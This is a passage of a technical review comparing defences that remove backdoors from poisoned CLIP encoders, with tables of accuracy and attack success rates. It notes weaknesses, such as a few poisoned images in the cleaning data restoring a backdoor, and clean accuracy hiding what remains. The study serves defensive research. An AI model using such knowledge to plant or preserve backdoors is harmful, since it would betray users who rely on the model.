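RoCLIP lost 9 to 10.5 points of accuracy, and PAR beat it on both accuracy and attack success rate (ASR) for all seven triggers. RoCLIP left a lower ASR than CleanCLIP on three of the four overlay triggers but lost more accuracy. A search over RoCLIP's settings on BadNet-Stripes found no better trade-off. A learning rate of 5e-6 gave 48.2% accuracy and 82.0% ASR, and 2e-5 gave 40.7% and 45.0%.

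These results show that RoCLIP is a poor choice for cleaning a finished model, but not how well it protects a model during training. RoCLIP's data also kept reinforcing the backdoor, while CleanCLIP and PAR used only trusted pairs.

### Larger thresholds and other encoders

Raising $\tau$ is PAR's way of choosing another point on the trade-off. On ViT-B/32, Singh and colleagues measured two higher values:

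| $\tau$ | Mean similarity to old embeddings | BadNet-Stripes (accuracy / ASR) | Blended-Triangles (accuracy / ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15 | −0.075 | 54.4% / 50.1% | 54.9% / 15.6% |
| 2.25 | −0.125 | 53.4% / 44.2% | 54.4% / 14.7% |
| 2.30 | −0.150 | 52.3% / 40.6% | 53.8% / 12.1% |

Raising $\tau$ from 2.15 to 2.30 removed 4.5 points of ASR on the striped patch and about 3 on the triangles for each point of accuracy lost. Raising CleanCLIP's learning rate removed about 14 points of ASR per point of accuracy on the striped patch, although that was on ResNet-50. At the 4.5-point rate, ASR on the striped patch would still be far above 5% after several more points of lost accuracy, although Singh and colleagues write that a larger $\tau$ can reduce ASR "significantly". The complete removal they report for ResNet-50 evidently doesn't carry over to ViT-B/32 at these thresholds.

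On a larger encoder, ViT-L/14, PAR removed much more of the backdoor than CleanCLIP but lost more accuracy. With BadNet-Stripes, accuracy fell from 73.5% to 68.7% after CleanCLIP and 65.8% after PAR, while ASR was 84.5% after CleanCLIP and 0.0% after PAR. With Blended-Text, accuracy was 68.9% after CleanCLIP and 65.2% after PAR, and ASR was 83.4% and 17.0%, respectively. Singh and colleagues call PAR's extra accuracy loss marginal, though it is 3 to 4 points. Most defenders would accept it, because CleanCLIP left the backdoor almost intact.

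For a version of SigLIP, whose loss has a different scale, they raised $\tau$ to 3.4 without searching for the best value. That corresponds to a mean similarity of −0.7, so the new embeddings point largely away from the old ones. Accuracy fell by only about 5 points, from 74.8% to 70.1% on BadNet-Stripes and from 74.7% to 69.3% on Blended-Text. ASR ended at 36.6% and 30.9%, compared with 56.8% and 87.6% after CleanCLIP. This fits the geometric argument that distance from the old embeddings is, by itself, a poor indicator of either accuracy or backdoor removal.

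### Cleaning the same model twice

PAR only pushes a model away from its latest poisoned state, and an attacker who knows this could exploit it. Suppose someone cleans a model with PAR, and the attacker then poisons it again. A second round of cleaning has to move the model away from this new poisoned state, but the original poisoned model is already far from that state. Fine-tuning could therefore satisfy the loss by restoring the original backdoor.

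Singh and colleagues tested this with Blended-Stripes:

| Stage | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 58.6% | 98.6% |
| After PAR | 53.5% | 0.1% |
| Poisoned again | 53.7% | 98.0% |
| After PAR again | 48.2% | 0.1% |

The model didn't return to the old backdoor. This was a mild test, because PAR removes this trigger more easily than most and the attacker didn't optimise the poison to resist it. But each round of cleaning lowered accuracy by more than 5 points and poisoning didn't restore it, so the losses would add up for a defender who cleans repeatedly as a precaution.

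### CleanerCLIP: rewriting captions

Xun, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *CleanerCLIP*, keep both of CleanCLIP's losses and add a third that uses rewritten captions. In each epoch they pick a small random set of trusted pairs. For each pair they produce a short caption that keeps the main content of the original and a false one in which they have replaced the adjectives, the verb or the nouns at random. The extra loss pulls the image towards its true short caption and away from both the other short captions and the false ones:

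$$\mathcal{L}=\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{CleanCLIP}}+\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{captions}}$$

Xun and colleagues argue that random replacements disrupt whatever wording the attacker has tied to the trigger. The images still don't contain the trigger, so this loss, like CleanCLIP's, affects the backdoor only indirectly.

They tested the method on OpenAI's ResNet-50 model, poisoned with 1,500 of 500,000 pairs. Two of the triggers are new here: SIG, a faint wave pattern, and SSBA, a nearly invisible pattern that differs from image to image.

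| Trigger | Poisoned model | CleanCLIP | CleanerCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 59.32% / 91.28% | 52.62% / 1.88% | 52.64% / 0.45% |
| Blended | 59.35% / 68.7% | 52.68% / 13.29% | 52.61% / 12.84% |
| SIG | 59.59% / 80.08% | 52.17% / 10.06% | 52.36% / 1.41% |
| WaNet | 59.53% / 91.83% | 52.74% / 0.53% | 52.61% / 0.15% |
| SSBA | 58.48% / 50.08% | 55.02% / 3.87% | 54.91% / 1.06% |
| BadCLIP | 58.77% / 99.27% | 52.61% / 69.87% | 51.29% / 17.85% |

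The improvement is clear on SIG, at about the same accuracy, but there is almost none on Blended. After CleanerCLIP, "banana" was still among the model's ten best guesses for 46.7% of images with the Blended trigger. On BadCLIP, ASR fell by another 52 points and accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which is a good trade-off but not an improvement on both measures.

Xun and colleagues rewrote 1,000 captions per epoch for five of the triggers and 3,000 for BadCLIP, because they knew it was a stronger attack. A defender wouldn't know which attack had been used, but could probably rewrite 3,000 every time. On the BadCLIP model, going from 50 captions to 3,000 reduced accuracy only from 51.53% to 51.29%. Xun and colleagues also found that giving the new loss more weight improved protection. They tried five combinations of the two temperatures that set how strongly the loss responds to true and false captions,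 and settled on 0.3 for both.

The CleanCLIP baseline is the weak part of this comparison. CleanCLIP and CleanerCLIP used the same learning rate, 4.5e-6, and Xun and colleagues report no search for a better one for CleanCLIP. CleanerCLIP's advantage on SIG suggests that rewriting captions improves the trade-off between accuracy and ASR for some triggers. On BadCLIP, a higher learning rate might have given CleanCLIP a similar reduction in ASR for a similar loss of accuracy.

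### EftCLIP: choosing the trusted pairs

*Robust Defense Strategies for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* proposes EftCLIP, which follows CleanCLIP's fine-tuning procedure, including its default learning rate of 1e-5, but trains on different pairs. It uses the poisoned model to list the objects in an image, then uses FastSAM, a model that outlines objects, to find them. If the poisoned model lists an umbrella and FastSAM doesn't find one, EftCLIP treats "umbrella" as a sign of a backdoor. It also records which real objects appear in the affected images and gives those objects more weight when selecting trusted pairs for fine-tuning.

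| Model | Poisoned | CleanCLIP | EftCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's | 58.40% / 94.60% | 57.00% / 17.00% | 58.20% / 13.87% |
| Trained on 3 million pairs | 19.04% / 99.94% | 18.10% / 10.60% | 19.42% / 9.70% |

EftCLIP's reported results are better than CleanCLIP's on both measures, but the two methods don't seem to have been tested on the same poisoned model. The figures for the poisoned and CleanCLIP models are the same, or almost the same, as those Bansal and colleagues published for a backdoor with the target "banana", while EftCLIP's target was "umbrella". The comparison therefore seems to reuse published results instead of rerunning CleanCLIP. With ASR gaps of only 1 to 3 points, it doesn't show that EftCLIP improves the trade-off between backdoor removal and accuracy.

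On models with three other triggers, EftCLIP left ASRs between 8.4% and 12.3%, all above the 5% limit. It reached 0% only on a model trained on a million pairs, whose accuracy rose from 9.60% to 10.28%.

The method also needs images that contain the trigger, since the two lists would not be expected to differ without it. The experiments added the known trigger to 500 or 1,000 photos, and the method detected 87 to 90% of them. A defender with only clean photos couldn't create these triggered images. The study varied the detector's confidence threshold, the length of the object lists, and the size and position of the patch, but measured only the detection rate. The effect of these settings on accuracy and ASR after cleaning is unknown.

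### GARD: computing the image alterations

CleanCLIP removed the striped overlay when Singh and colleagues added stripes to its image alterations, but that required knowing what the trigger looked like. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *GARD*, avoid the guess by using the model itself to compute alterations. For an image $x$ and the image encoder $f$, they search for the faint change $\delta$ that moves the embedding furthest:

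$$\delta^*=\arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty\le\epsilon}\left[1-\cos\big(f(x+\delta),f(x)\big)\right]$$

No pixel value may change by more than $\epsilon$, which is 8/255 by default. A similar search finds a patch of 32 by 32 pixels to paste over the centre of the image. GARD then trains the encoder to give the altered images the same embedding as the original, which it treats as fixed:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{CLIP}}+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{faint}}+0.8\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{patch}}$$

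Each of the added losses is the average of one minus the cosine similarity between altered and original images.

The method assumes that a backdoored encoder is unusually sensitive to trigger-like changes, so the search should tend to find them. Wang and colleagues tested this on 256 photos and two backdoored models, without giving the search the trigger or the target. One model had a BadVision backdoor, whose trigger is a faint pattern optimised to cover the whole image. On this model, the faint change found by the search raised the probability of the attacker's target by 30.6 percentage points, while the patch it found raised it by only 0.03. On the other model, which had a BadCLIP patch as its trigger, the patch found by the search raised the probability by 3.4 points and the faint change by 0.1. Each type of trigger evidently needs its own search. Without the patch loss, cleaning left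 the BadCLIP backdoor with an ASR of 99.84%.

Their results on ViT-B/32 are striking. BadEncoder uses a large white patch.

| Trigger | Poisoned model | CleanCLIP | PAR | GARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 60.03% / 99.92% | 54.91% / 31.46% | 54.66% / 41.16% | 59.36% / 0.10% |
| Blended | 60.18% / 99.86% | 54.94% / 0.12% | 51.59% / 0.08% | 59.23% / 0.01% |
| SIG | 60.08% / 99.55% | 55.24% / 7.96% | 54.77% / 43.16% | 57.61% / 0.88% |
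| BadEncoder | 62.94% / 99.38% | 55.32% / 0.04% | 51.63% / 0.07% | 61.66% / 0.05% |
| BadCLIP | 60.58% / 99.94% | 54.78% / 77.48% | 53.70% / 19.59% | 61.01% / 0.82% |
| BadVision | 61.30% / 99.56% | 54.96% / 18.35% | 51.94% / 11.81% | 60.39% / 0.63% |

On ResNet-50, GARD also brought every ASR below 1%, but with larger losses of accuracy, up to 6.2 points.

The accuracies of CleanCLIP, PAR and GARD aren't comparable because the methods trained on different data. CleanCLIP and PAR used 500,000 image-text pairs from the web. GARD used 20,000 labelled ImageNet photos with captions naming their classes, so it trained on the same 1,000 categories as the accuracy test. Training on those photos with the multimodal loss alone raised the BadCLIP model's accuracy from 60.58% to 62.66% and the BadVision model's from 61.30% to 63.39%. Adding GARD's other loss terms lowered accuracy by 1.7 and 3.0 points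 from those higher figures, a drop obscured by the gain from the labelled photos.

Wang and colleagues also ran the other methods on GARD's 20,000 photos. PAR's ASR rose to between 78% and 99.9% on four of the six triggers, and CleanCLIP's rose to between 81% and 99.9% on the same four. They give no accuracies for this test, so it can't be used to compare the methods' trade-offs between backdoor removal and accuracy. They also don't report adjusting the learning rates, even though CleanCLIP now had only a twenty-fifth as many steps to change the weights.

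The main comparison didn't use PAR's own settings either. Wang and colleagues followed *InverTune* and started with a learning rate of 3e-6 instead of 3e-5. They also used batches of 64, which meant about 64 times as many steps as in the original runs. On ResNet-50, PAR cut attack success rates to at most 2.5%, but accuracy was only 49 to 50.5%. This is a very different trade-off from the one in the original runs.

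GARD seems to work across a range of settings. All four values of $\epsilon$ tested kept the BadVision model's ASR below 1%, and 4/255 gave higher accuracy (61.11%) and lower ASR (0.42%) than the default. On BadCLIP, a patch of 16 pixels left an ASR of 6.64%, but 24 pixels or more brought it below 1%. Wang and colleagues didn't vary the learning rate or the weights of the two added losses. They did test attacks designed to resist GARD, and these also ended with ASRs below 1%.

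The method is much more sensitive to poisoned images in its cleaning data. Adding one image with the BadCLIP trigger and the attacker's label to the 20,000 clean photos raised the final ASR from 0.82% to 19.03%, and adding two raised it to 68.68%. Accuracy stayed between 60% and 61%, so checking accuracy alone would not reveal the failure.

On ASR alone, GARD has the best results of these methods. It is hard to attribute them to the labelled photos, since in the ablation, training on those photos without the added losses left ASRs of 99.90% and 73.87%. GARD probably improves the trade-off between backdoor removal and accuracy for the triggers tested. The size of the improvement is unclear without accuracies for the other methods on the same photos, and the tests didn't include Singh and colleagues' structured triggers.

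### The same trigger in different studies

The PAR, CleanerCLIP and GARD studies each cleaned a ResNet-50 model that had a BadCLIP backdoor. The poisoned models had similar accuracies (58.4 to 58.8%) and ASRs (about 99%).

| Study | Method | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | CleanCLIP | 53.8% | 40.1% |
| | PAR | 53.4% | 30.4% |
| Xun and colleagues | CleanCLIP | 52.61% | 69.87% |
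| | CleanerCLIP | 51.29% | 17.85% |
| Wang and colleagues | CleanCLIP | 52.38% | 19.97% |
| | PAR | 50.46% | 2.50% |
| | GARD | 54.88% | 0.03% |

CleanCLIP's ASR ranges from 20% to 70%, a wider gap than the one between most pairs of methods. Different learning rates can't explain all of this gap, because Xun and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both ran CleanCLIP at a learning rate of 4.5e-6 for 10 epochs on 500,000 pairs in batches of 64, and their ASRs still differ by 50 points. Their poisoned models had different targets, "banana" and "mushroom", and Wang and colleagues spent twice as many epochs implanting the backdoor. Evidently, two models that look equally poisoned before cleaning can respond very differently to the same cleaning, so a trade-off frontier built from several papers' results would mix differences between methods with differences between backdoors.

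## Retrieval, cleaning data and the sources of accuracy loss

Cleaned models have similar accuracy regardless of which trigger they carried. After cleaning with PAR, Singh and colleagues' eight ResNet-50 models had ImageNet accuracies between 52.9% and 54.4%, although their attack success rates (ASRs) ranged from 0.0% to 42.4%. The model with the highest ASR was among the least accurate. Much of the accuracy loss may therefore come from fine-tuning itself, which uses far narrower data than the 400 million pairs on which OpenAI's model was trained.

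### Cleaning a model that has no backdoor

One way to test this is to clean an unpoisoned model with identical settings. It has no backdoor to remove, so any accuracy it loses is a cost of the procedure. Singh and colleagues ran this control with PAR on OpenAI's original ResNet-50. The second row below averages their eight poisoned models:

| Model | ImageNet accuracy | COCO retrieval, top five |
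|---|---|---|
| Unpoisoned | 59.6% → 54.3% | 72.8% → 70.0% |
| Poisoned | 57.6% → 53.4% | 73.2% → 70.7% |

The unpoisoned model lost 5.3 points on ImageNet, and the poisoned ones lost 4.2. The poisoned models started about 2 points lower because most of them had been fine-tuned for five epochs on 400,000 CC3M pairs during the attack, so part of the same loss had already happened.

The final accuracies, which make a fairer comparison, differ by 0.9 points, out of a total fall of 6.2 points from OpenAI's original model. Even that gap may come from the extra fine-tuning during poisoning, or partly from chance, since the standard deviation of PAR's accuracy across repeated runs was as high as 0.6 points. A better control would fine-tune OpenAI's model on the same 400,000 pairs without the poison before running PAR.

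At fixed settings, removing the backdoor seems to reduce accuracy very little. Verma et al. instead searched for settings that brought ASR down to 5%. In such a search, a backdoor that is harder to remove leads to lower accuracy because it requires stronger fine-tuning.

The control can't show how much of the loss comes from the data, because PAR also pushes the unpoisoned model away from its original embeddings.

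### Fine-tuning with the multimodal loss alone

Results from Wang and colleagues help to separate the two. They fine-tuned poisoned ViT-B/32 models on 500,000 pairs from CC3M, once with the multimodal loss alone and once with CleanCLIP:

| Trigger | Points lost, multimodal loss alone | Points lost, CleanCLIP | ASR, multimodal loss alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 3.61 | 5.12 | 44.09% |
| Blended | 3.45 | 5.24 | 75.71% |
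| SIG | 3.63 | 4.84 | 22.81% |
| BadEncoder | 6.54 | 7.62 | 0.12% |
| BadCLIP | 3.59 | 5.80 | 89.61% |
| BadVision | 4.87 | 6.34 | 38.14% |

The multimodal loss alone produced between 62% and 86% of CleanCLIP's accuracy loss, often with much of the backdoor still in place.

The same fine-tuning can also raise accuracy. Poisoning with BadVision had reduced one ResNet-50 model's accuracy to 51.16%, and fine-tuning with the multimodal loss raised it to 54.72%. Four other ResNet-50 models fell from 57–59% to between 54.56% and 54.81%. Accuracy seems to rise or fall towards a level that depends on the data and the settings.

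Different data can change that level. The BadCLIP model in the table ended at 56.99% when fine-tuned on CC3M pairs and at 62.66% when fine-tuned with the same loss on 20,000 labelled ImageNet photos. The backdoor survived both times, so its removal can't explain the difference. But the ImageNet photos cover the same categories as the test, so the higher score doesn't show that the model kept its other abilities.

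CC3M may be a poor match for ImageNet because its creators replaced many specific names in the captions with more general terms. ImageNet includes more than a hundred dog breeds, and captions that seldom name a breed do little to preserve the model's ability to tell breeds apart. The models that Bansal and colleagues trained from scratch had seen only CC3M, and they lost less than a point of accuracy when fine-tuned on CC3M pairs with CleanCLIP's default settings.

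### Retrieval on ordinary images

Retrieval accuracy falls less than classification accuracy in most of these experiments. After PAR, the ResNet-50 models ranked a correct COCO caption in the top five for 70.2% to 71.3% of images, down from 72.5% to 73.9%. The average loss was 2.5 points, or 3.5% of the starting score, compared with 7.3% on ImageNet. *InverTune* measures retrieval using the top ten captions. In its tests, fine-tuning with the multimodal loss alone lowered accuracy by about 4 points on ImageNet for five of six triggers and by 1.1 to 3.3 points on COCO.

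Before cleaning, the poisoned models had already lost about 2 points of ImageNet accuracy from their fine-tuning on CC3M, yet seven of the eight scored slightly higher on COCO than OpenAI's original model. COCO captions describe everyday scenes in ordinary sentences, so they are probably closer to CC3M's captions than ImageNet's class names are.

Stronger cleaning can remove this advantage. A ViT-B/32 model backdoored with the striped patch lost 5.4 points on ImageNet and 3.0 on COCO at PAR's default threshold of 2.15. At a threshold of 2.30, it lost 7.5 points on both.

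For SigLIP, which Singh and colleagues cleaned with PAR at an untuned threshold, retrieval suffered more than classification:

| Trigger | Method | ImageNet accuracy | COCO retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blended-Text | Poisoned model | 74.7% | 85.1% |
| | CleanCLIP | 68.4% | 79.9% |
| | PAR | 69.3% | 72.7% |
| BadNet-Stripes | Poisoned model | 74.8% | 85.0% |
| | CleanCLIP | 70.2% | 80.4% |
| | PAR | 70.1% | 74.4% |

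The two methods preserve ImageNet accuracy about equally well, but PAR's retrieval scores are 6 to 7 points lower. Someone who needs the model for other images, such as satellite photos, can't infer the loss from ImageNet or COCO and would have to measure it on their own task.

### The same backdoor in classification and retrieval

Backdoor removal can differ by task even more than accuracy does. On ViT-B/32 with the triangle overlay, PAR left an ASR of 15.9% on ImageNet and 91.5% on COCO, and both figures are the same in the version Singh and colleagues published in 2026. Raising the threshold to 2.30 lowered the ASR only to 12.1% on ImageNet and 89.2% on COCO.

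Part of this gap comes from the top-five rule for retrieval, since the pool can contain many captions about bananas. If one caption in 100 mentioned bananas, a model that ranked captions at random would have a retrieval ASR of

$$1-0.99^5\approx 4.9\%$$

while a random classifier would have an ASR of 0.1%.

*InverTune* gives a more direct measurement by reporting ImageNet ASR for the same models at different cut-offs. A simplified version of its defence only partly removed the BadNet backdoor, leaving an ASR of 23.24%. This rose to 58.98% when an attack counted as successful if the target was among the model's top five guesses. The full defence removed the backdoor much more thoroughly, and the same change raised its ASR only from 0.02% to 0.46%. Counting the top five guesses therefore makes a partly removed backdoor look much stronger but has little effect once the backdoor is nearly gone.

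The triangle result doesn't depend only on this rule. Singh and colleagues also found that the cleaned model ranked a correct caption first for 43.4% of ordinary images but only 2.1% of images with triangles. For the model with the striped overlay, the figures were 39.9% and 36.6%. The triangles have low contrast and probably don't hide much of the picture, so the image encoder must still respond strongly to them.

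The backdoor is sometimes weaker in retrieval than in classification. With the striped patch on ResNet-50, PAR left an ASR of 42.4% on ImageNet and 20.9% on COCO. On the larger ViT-L/14, the striped patch had an ASR of 100.0% on ImageNet before cleaning but only 22.6% on COCO. The poisoned captions follow templates such as "an image of" plus the target, which are more like the captions used for classification than COCO's sentences, so the patch's link to the target may only partly carry over to retrieval.

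PAR left a higher ASR on COCO than on ImageNet in 13 of the 15 combinations of trigger and encoder. Six models met the 5% limit of Verma et al. on both datasets, and the other nine failed on both. The task mattered more for CleanCLIP in *InverTune*, where the WaNet backdoor had an ASR of 24.98% on ImageNet and 64.83% on COCO.

### Synthetic pairs

Trusted pairs are hard to obtain, so Singh and colleagues also tried PAR with SynthCLIP, a dataset whose images come from a text-to-image model. They cleaned two ViT-B/32 models with the same threshold and training settings as before:

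| Trigger | Cleaning data | ImageNet (accuracy / ASR) | COCO (top five / ASR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet-Stripes | 250,000 pairs from CC3M | 54.4% / 50.1% | 69.5% / 53.5% |
| | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 50.0% / 15.9% | 71.0% / 22.6% |
| | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 48.0% / 3.7% | 69.4% / 8.8% |
| Blended-Text | 250,000 pairs from CC3M | 56.1% / 37.3% | 70.2% / 45.4% |
| | 250,000 synthetic pairs | 49.5% / 5.9% | 70.2% / 15.1% |
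| | 500,000 synthetic pairs | 49.3% / 5.2% | 70.2% / 11.0% |

On ImageNet, synthetic pairs removed more of the backdoor but also lowered accuracy more. For the striped patch, switching to 250,000 synthetic pairs lowered ASR by about 8 points for each extra point of accuracy lost, while raising PAR's threshold on the same model lowered it by only 4.5. In retrieval, ASR fell by more than half and the score on ordinary images stayed the same or rose, so there was no such trade-off.

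Singh and colleagues suggest that ImageNet accuracy fell because the synthetic data differ so much from the model's original training data and because of the learning-rate schedule. They think better captions may explain the gain on COCO. Neither suggestion explains why ASR fell so much further. Unfamiliar images may produce larger gradients and so move the weights further at the same learning rate. If so, synthetic pairs act partly like a higher learning rate, and a fair comparison would need the whole frontier for each dataset.

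Singh and colleagues varied the threshold for both datasets when testing PAR on the striped patch with ResNet-50. The two curves were similar, with slightly lower accuracy for synthetic pairs, and complete removal was possible with both datasets. Synthetic data therefore seem to be a usable substitute when no trusted pairs are available, at least for someone who cares more about retrieval than about ImageNet classification.

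### COCO and SBU Captions as cleaning data

Bansal and colleagues changed the source of the data in a different way. They cleaned models trained on CC3M with 100,000 pairs from COCO or SBU Captions:

| Trigger | COCO pairs (accuracy / ASR) | SBU pairs (accuracy / ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| BadNet | 15.03% / 29.31% | 15.14% / 2.5% |
| Blended | 14.92% / 0% | 14.98% / 19.74% |
| WaNet | 15.42% / 3.79% | 15.26% / 5.4% |
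| Label-consistent | 15.00% / 5.96% | 15.06% / 0.04% |

All eight accuracies lie within half a point of each other, while ASR ranges from 0% to 29.31%, so accuracy can't be used to tell which combinations removed the backdoor. SBU pairs removed far more of the BadNet backdoor than COCO pairs did, but COCO pairs removed far more of the Blended one.

Bansal and colleagues attribute the loss of nearly 4 points to the mismatch between these captions and CC3M. That is plausible, but the learning rate and self-supervised weight were also far above their defaults. Fine-tuning on CC3M pairs with the same settings would show how much of the loss comes from the change of data.

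### The amount and purity of the data

More trusted data can reduce ASR without costing accuracy, and sometimes improves both. Singh and colleagues repeated PAR on ResNet-50 with smaller samples of CC3M:

| Trusted pairs | BadNet-Stripes (accuracy / ASR) | Blended-Stripes (accuracy / ASR) |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 48.4% / 76.8% | 48.4% / 13.4% |
| 100,000 | 48.8% / 56.0% | 48.1% / 0.5% |
| 250,000 | 53.0% / 42.4% | 53.5% / 0.1% |

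Using 250,000 pairs instead of 100,000 preserved 4 to 5 points of accuracy, about as much as the remaining loss. If the number of epochs was the same, training on the smaller samples also took fewer steps, so longer training can't explain their lower accuracy.

GARD also benefits from more data. When Wang and colleagues increased its sample from 1,000 to 20,000 ImageNet photos, the BadVision model's ASR fell from 87.59% to 0.63% and its accuracy rose from 59.81% to 60.39%.

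In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, using more data improved backdoor removal but not accuracy. When CleanCLIP used 100,000 pairs instead of 10,000, average ASR over four triggers fell from 21.65% to 7.21%, while average accuracy stayed at 18.45%. The models had seen these pairs, or similar ones, throughout their original training, which may be why even a small sample preserved their accuracy.

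Poison in the cleaning data can reduce the benefit of a larger sample. When Singh and colleagues added 50 images with the striped overlay to PAR's 250,000 pairs (one in 5,000), the final ASR rose from 0.1% to 10.7% and accuracy fell from 53.5% to 50.8%. PAR still removed most of the backdoor, but the ASR exceeded the 5% limit.

### Labelled photos

Supervised fine-tuning is the extreme case of matching the cleaning data to the test, because it uses labelled examples of the test classes. With 50 ImageNet photos per class, Bansal and colleagues reduced ASR to between 0% and 0.17% for all four triggers. Accuracy was between 40% and 41.5%, more than twice the models' zero-shot accuracy.

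That accuracy mostly reflects how many labels the model has seen. For the BadNet model, it was 12.43% with five photos per class, well below the model's zero-shot accuracy of 19.06%, and rose to 21.88% with ten and 40.86% with 50. ASR was 0% in all three cases. None of these figures measures how well the encoder would still work with captions for other categories.

The ASR isn't comparable with the zero-shot figures either, because the backdoor links the trigger to captions about bananas and the new classifier doesn't use captions. The trigger can also distort the embeddings even when the ASR is low. Here it still moved them further than it did after CleanCLIP.

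### Encoders inside vision-language assistants

Many assistants that answer questions about images combine CLIP's image encoder with a language model. Singh and colleagues argue that their backdoors don't simply carry over to such assistants, because they aren't effective without CLIP's text encoder. That argument applies to the link between the trigger and the target caption, but it doesn't rule out that the trigger changes what the language model receives from the image encoder.

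BadVision's trigger moves the image embedding towards one the attacker has chosen, so the attack doesn't need the text encoder. Wang and colleagues found that cleaning the BadVision model with GARD raised the average similarity between the embeddings of photos and their triggered copies from 0.548 to only 0.817. On the BadCLIP model, the similarity rose from 0.309 to 0.993. Two encoders with ASRs below 1% can therefore still differ a good deal in how far the trigger shifts their embeddings, and zero-shot tests alone can't show how the remaining shift would affect an assistant that uses the encoder.

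*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) tests defences on whole assistants, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B, including fine-tuning on clean data as a baseline. It measures performance on ordinary images partly by CIDEr, which scores how closely generated captions match human ones. A loss of CIDEr can't be converted into a loss of zero-shot accuracy. Cleaning an assistant also changes different weights from cleaning the encoder before an assistant is built on it.

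## Choosing settings when the trigger is unknown

A defender has to choose the learning rate, training length and loss weights without being able to measure the attack success rate (ASR). They could copy a paper's defaults, use the strongest settings that keep the accuracy loss within a chosen limit, train for as long as their computing resources allow, or test settings on a backdoor they planted themselves. Published results let us check how well each rule would have worked.

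### What a defender can measure

The defender has the suspect model, every cleaned version of it and some trusted image-text pairs. They can use public test sets to measure clean accuracy on ImageNet and retrieval scores on COCO, and trusted pairs held back from training to measure the multimodal and self-supervised losses. They can also measure how far cleaning has moved the weights, or the embeddings of ordinary images, from their original values.

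None of these measurements involves the trigger, so the defender still doesn't know the ASR on the real trigger or how far the trigger shifts an image's embedding. The defender can paste their own patterns onto photos and count the wrong answers, but this tests only those patterns.

Clean accuracy is a poor guide to how much of a backdoor remains. After CleanCLIP, the eight ResNet-50 models that Singh and colleagues tested had clean accuracies between 52.9% and 53.8%, but their ASRs ranged from 0.0% to 62.3%. Of the two models with 52.9% accuracy, one had lost its WaNet backdoor completely, while the other still had an ASR of 48.7% with the triangle overlay. Across all eight models, the correlation between accuracy and ASR is about 0.07.

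Retrieval scores are no more informative. The same eight models ranked a correct COCO caption in the top five for 69.7% to 70.4% of images, but their retrieval ASRs ranged from 5.1% to 76.0%.

The distance from the original embeddings also doesn't help the defender judge how much of the backdoor is left. PAR pushes every model to about the same distance, set by its threshold of 2.15, yet it left ASRs from 0.0% to 42.4% on ResNet-50 and up to 50.1% on ViT-B/32. In the PAR run on the text watermark, the multimodal loss rose and then fell while ASR kept falling, so the direction of the loss wouldn't have helped either.

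### Copying published defaults

Using default settings makes sense if they worked on the researchers' models and if the suspect model and its backdoor are probably similar to those the researchers tested. The first condition is doubtful for CleanCLIP. With its default settings, Bansal and colleagues reduced ASR below 5% on only one of their four main test models. They also did not use the default learning rate of 1e-5 when they cleaned a poisoned version of OpenAI's model, which is closer than the main test models to what a defender is likely to have downloaded.

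A published learning rate is also hard to reuse on its own, because its effect depends on the number of steps. When Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP at its default learning rate, but with larger batches and less than a third of the default number of steps, the striped patch still had an ASR of 89.1%. Keeping the published rate but using larger batches makes the cleaning much weaker.

The suspect model may not resemble the models used in published tests, which is a problem across research on backdoor defences. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on these defences from 2018 to 2025. Over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, two benchmarks of very small images, and only about 20% on ImageNet. Most evaluations used simple, visible patches as triggers, and very few included an attacker who knew about the defence. Abad and colleagues also ran more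 than 3,000 experiments and found that a defence's effectiveness varied substantially with the set-up. They list bias in the choice of settings among the main gaps in the field.

Those experiments used image classifiers, not CLIP, but CLIP results vary in the same way. After cleaning with CleanCLIP, the attack success rate of the BadCLIP trigger ranged from 20% to 90%, depending on who planted the backdoor and who chose the settings.

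### Spending an accuracy budget

A defender can instead set a limit on accuracy loss and use the strongest cleaning that stays within it. In *Pick your Poison*, a study of backdoors in image classifiers, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) set the limit at 2 percentage points and stopped any defence that exceeded it. They say they know of no other work on backdoor defences that states such a limit.

This rule makes sense only if ASR falls as cleaning gets stronger. With the striped patch, ASR fell when Singh and colleagues raised CleanCLIP's learning rate, but raising the weight of the self-supervised loss lowered accuracy without lowering ASR. A defender who applied the rule by raising that weight would therefore lose accuracy without weakening the backdoor.

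Even where both settings lower ASR, the same loss of accuracy can pay for very different amounts of cleaning. Singh and colleagues ran CleanCLIP for five epochs at 3e-5 and for 10 epochs at 2e-5:

| CleanCLIP run on the striped patch | ImageNet accuracy | COCO retrieval | ASR on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 epochs at 3e-5 | 49.8% | 67.2% | 16.8% |
| 10 epochs at 2e-5 | 49.7% | 67.8% | 33.0% |

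The two models are indistinguishable on ordinary images, but one has twice the ASR of the other. Worse cleaning can also lower accuracy. With too few trusted pairs, for example, PAR left the model with both lower accuracy and a higher ASR. Lost accuracy measures damage to the model, only some of which affects the backdoor.

The size of the allowed accuracy loss matters too. In the CleanCLIP runs on the striped patch, the mildest setting lost 2.1 points, so a 2-point limit would have ruled out all five, including the one that barely weakened the backdoor. Using trusted data equal to 1% of the training set, Lukas and Kerschbaum couldn't remove most backdoors from CLIP within 2 points, and removing them fully lowered accuracy by up to 8. Their model had a test accuracy of 73%, well above the roughly 60% that ViT-B/32 reaches zero-shot, so they were probably testing a classifier trained on labelled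 images. Their exact figures may not apply to zero-shot accuracy, but they also suggest that a 2-point limit can be too strict to allow full removal.

Fine-tuning itself lowers zero-shot accuracy, whether or not it removes the backdoor. A defender can measure this drop without knowing anything about the backdoor by fine-tuning with the multimodal loss alone, using the same data and schedule. If that drop already reaches the limit the defender will accept, better data will probably help more than milder cleaning.

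### Training for as long as possible

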